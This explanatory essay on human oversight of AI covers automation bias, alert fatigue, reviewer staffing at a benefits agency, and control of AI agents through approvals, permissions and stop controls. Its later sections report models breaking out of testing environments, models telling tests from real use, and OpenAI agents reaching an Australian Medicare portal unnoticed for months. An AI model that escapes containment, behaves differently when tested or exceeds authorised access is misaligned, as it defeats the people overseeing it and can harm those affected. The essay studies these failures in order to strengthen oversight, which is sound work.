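Sterz and colleagues don't expect the overseer to know everything. At the benefits agency, the screen should at least show which earnings figure the software used and where it came from, so she can compare it with a payslip. She also has to know what "reject" does. If it restores the full payment, she can use it freely, but if it suspends the case for a month, it could hurt the claimant she is trying to help.

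Seeing the software's answer first can distort how a person reads everything else. A judge who has seen a high risk score, for example, may notice mainly the facts that fit it. One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think for themselves. Their 199 participants received advice on making meals healthier. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when the advice was only explained to them. But they liked the methods less, so an employer who goes by staff satisfaction may choose the wrong design.

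A smaller experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Despite a common objection to the method, recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer.

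More disagreement can also mean more errors overall. As before, suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and reject 1% of its correct outputs. That leaves 395 errors in 10,000 cases. If recording their own judgement first raised those rates to 50% and 2%, reviewers would catch 50 more errors but reject 95 more correct outputs, leaving 440 errors.

### Too many warnings

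Showing people more information can make them ignore it, a problem called alert fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues measured it among 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017). Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder that appeared during a patient's visit. At that rate, clinicians who accepted 40 of every 100 reminders that appeared alone would accept about 28 of 100 that appeared in pairs and 20 of 100 that appeared in threes.

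Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats, but Ancker and colleagues found no sign that new alerts became less effective over time. The easiest remedy may therefore be to stop repeating the same warning about the same patient. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may have more urgent problems, so clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders.

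### Time to look

If reviewers spend six minutes on each of the agency's 1,200 daily cases, the work takes 120 hours a day, which requires 15 people on eight-hour shifts.

Fifteen reviewers is the minimum, because that number leaves no time for breaks, meetings or difficult files. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the agency needs 20. If each is also present on only 220 of the agency's 250 working days, it must employ about 23. An agency that hires three reviewers instead gives them at most 72 seconds per case, even if its policy requires meaningful review.

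If a team had just enough reviewing time for its usual caseload, say 120 hours a day, a 10% rise in cases would leave 12 hours of work unfinished every day. Claimants would wait longer if payments needed approval, and nobody would check the excess cases if payments went out unless someone objected. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers slow the system's output, which would at least make the shortage visible to managers.

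The agency could instead review fewer cases. If it checked all 200 proposals to cut or stop a payment and a random 50 of the 1,000 proposals to continue one, the reviews would take 25 hours, enough work for just over four people with six hours each for casework. The random sample matters because a continued payment may be too low.

Faas and colleagues found that people who choose which cases to review don't necessarily pick the most useful ones. In their workshops on exam grading, some participants focused on borderline grades or on mistakes the AI seemed prone to make, while others chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing enjoyable cases can keep a bored reviewer working, but difficult ones may then go unreviewed.

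Software can also select the cases that a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. However, if the chosen probability is 95%, the right answer could be missing in as many as 60 of the agency's 1,200 daily cases. A reviewer limited to the set couldn't correct any of those, so she should be able to reject all the answers.

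### Practice at catching errors

Domain expertise helps, but a reviewer may still lack practice at catching the software's mistakes, since good software makes few of them. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can rationally turn their attention elsewhere. After a long time without bad consequences, people may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

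People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Airports respond by using software that projects fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. Wolfe and colleagues later tested a related method, in which people alternated between short practice sessions with feedback and many targets, and long periods with few targets. The practice helped them keep looking carefully, but partly by making them readier to report a target, so it can also produce more false alarms.

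The agency could plant 60 wrong proposals a day, four for each of 15 reviewers, and remove them before the payment run. Reviewing all 60 would take six hours. After 25 working days, each reviewer would have seen 100. A reviewer who caught 70 would probably have a true catch rate between about 60% and 80%, which is precise enough to show whether she needs help. But the agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Reviewers who become good at spotting swapped digits may still accept a claim that the software assessed under the wrong rule.

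Training people on a system's known failures before they start the job can also make them check its output more carefully. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the software failing during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment measured the effect soon after training, so an employer can't assume that one course will keep reviewers careful for years.

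### Freedom from penalty

A reviewer who knows that the software is wrong may still accept its answer if rejecting it would leave her worse off. Sterz and colleagues give the example of having to file a report after every override. Accountability can make people more attentive, but someone who doubts that she can explain her decision well may accept the output instead of overriding it.

At six minutes per case, a reviewer gets through 80 cases in eight hours. If each override requires a 15-minute form, four overrides take her an hour, and she finishes the day ten cases behind. Falling behind discourages her from overriding, even if her manager never threatens her. The agency could remove this disincentive by allowing extra time for the form and also asking her to give reasons for some of the proposals she accepts.

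A person's duties can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues imagine a human resources manager who must prevent unfair hiring but interview only the best candidates. If the software has unfairly marked some people down, correcting this means interviewing candidates who look weaker on paper, which she may be reluctant to do. Giving the fairness check to someone else would remove the conflict, as long as that person could add candidates to the interview list.

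Reviewers can also override too often. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed. A bonus for every override would also lead to too many overrides, so organisations should protect reviewers from punishment for disagreeing with the system without rewarding them for it.

### What happens when the system is off?

People will hesitate to stop a system if they have nothing to replace it with. Suppose an agency has 1,200 benefits cases to decide, and each takes 20 minutes without the software. Deciding them all would take 400 hours, or a full working day for 50 people. The agency has only 15 reviewers, who could decide 360 cases in a day.

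The agency therefore needs a safe default for the others. It could continue every existing payment at its last amount and use the 15 reviewers for new claims from people with no income. This would overpay some claimants, but overpaying someone for a week usually does less harm than leaving them without money. A hospital with one intensive-care bed has no such default, so it would need a written procedure and a doctor who has practised it.

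The people who take over must also still know how to do the work. The best-known evidence on this is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, but in only 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, so lack of training doesn't explain the fall.

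Critics pointed to other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have changed. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole fall to lost skill. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", his term for evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding.

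Even uncertain evidence can justify a precaution that takes little time. If each of the agency's 15 reviewers decided two cases a day without seeing the software's proposal, the work would take ten hours a day in total. It would keep the reviewers in practice and give the agency independent answers to compare with the software's. Doctors could similarly do some examinations without AI, but they might miss something the AI would have found. A hospital could reduce that risk by having the AI check the recording before the patient leaves.

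### When AI agents act without waiting

Everything so far assumes that the software produces one output and a person responds to it. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and uses the result of each to choose the next. The benefits agency might ask an agent to resolve a mismatch in a claimant's income records. The agent could look up her tax record, write to her employer, correct her file and change her payment.

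Suppose the agent takes 40 actions per case, or 48,000 a day. The agency could require approval before every action, require it only before actions with serious consequences, or let the agent work while people watch and can stop it. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Staff time per day | What people can prevent | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action, at 15 seconds each | 200 hours | Any single action they recognise as wrong | Harm from a series of steps that each look harmless |
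| Approve two consequential actions per case, at three minutes each | 120 hours | Wrong letters and payment changes | Harm from an action that the rules class as minor |
| Three people monitor, with a stop control | 24 hours | Further harm once they notice a problem | Anything that happens before they notice |

Approving every action requires more staff than reviewing finished cases and gives them only 15 seconds for each action. An approver would see that the agent is about to open a tax record, which is nearly always reasonable, but might not notice that the record belongs to someone else with the same name. Approving every action suits short tasks with few steps.

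Requiring human approval for consequential actions puts people's time where it can prevent the most harm, but someone must decide in advance which actions count as consequential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes control over what data a system may access from control over what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. Permission to read a claimant's file shouldn't include permission to change her payment. The payment system should enforce that rule rather than the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge which of its actions are serious.

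Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in large numbers. One letter asking an employer for payslips is harmless, but 5,000 sent by mistake could convince thousands of employers that their staff are under investigation. The agency could let the agent send only up to 50 letters an hour without approval.

Monitoring lets the agent work fastest, and people seem to move towards it as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval each time in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have given it harder tasks. Unlike the agency, which can't take back a letter once it is sent, programmers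 can usually undo a bad change to their code.

A person must be able to stop the system before it does harm. If the agent changes 100 payments an hour and a monitor needs 30 minutes to notice a fault, 50 claimants are affected before she acts. The agency can gain time by holding every change until the 5 p.m. payment run. Missile defence operators can't gain time this way, because they can't delay the incoming missile. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has closed a claimant's old file but not yet opened the new one. The agency should therefore decide beforehand which steps the agent must complete or reverse when someone stops it.

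Another option is to restrict what the agent can reach, so that fewer actions need approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to an isolated part of the computer reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. But isolation can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Testing beforehand could also miss dangerous abilities, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report.

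### Nobody can override what nobody has noticed

In June 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

Until August, it didn't matter whether OpenAI had a good stop button, because nobody knew there was a reason to press it. The number of actions an agent takes before someone stops it depends on how long people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. Suppose an agent takes 100 unwanted actions an hour. If the person monitoring it notices after five minutes and stops it a minute later, the agent will have taken ten. If she notices after 60 days, it could have taken 144,000, even with the same stop button. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what happened in Australia.

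The second delay matters because the operator of a portal may not know about the access until the developer reports it. The developer can stop its own agents, but only the operator can close the route they used, check the portal's records and tell the people affected.

Faster discovery requires records that the agent can't alter, alarms that sound when it contacts a system outside its task, and someone whose job is to respond to them. Too many alarms would bring back alert fatigue, so the developer should test how many real problems its staff catch among the false alarms. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. The developer needs both kinds of oversight because an agent working across several computers could look normal in each computer's records. The portal's operator should also monitor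 for problems itself rather than rely on a developer it may not know about.

On 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he warned that agents can carry out complex work with little or no human supervision, and that advanced systems have evaded safeguards and pursued objectives in ways their developers didn't anticipate. He said all human rights were at risk, including the rights to life, food, privacy and health. He asked companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models' behaviour and to share what they learn from safety incidents.

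Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", Global Issues reports. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, he wants the states where leading AI companies are based to require independent checks of what agents can do, and to make companies report serious incidents during testing or use. He also wants humans to remain responsible for an agent's actions. He complained that the world is "almost entirely reliant" on a few powerful companies to make the right choices, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

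The letter isn't binding, but its proposals would address different parts of the delay in the Medicare case. A duty to report within days could have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery in August and its report in September, but not the time between June and August, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. Shortening that earlier delay would have required better monitoring, which an independent check could have tested by having an agent make a harmless but unauthorised connection and timing how long the company took to notice.
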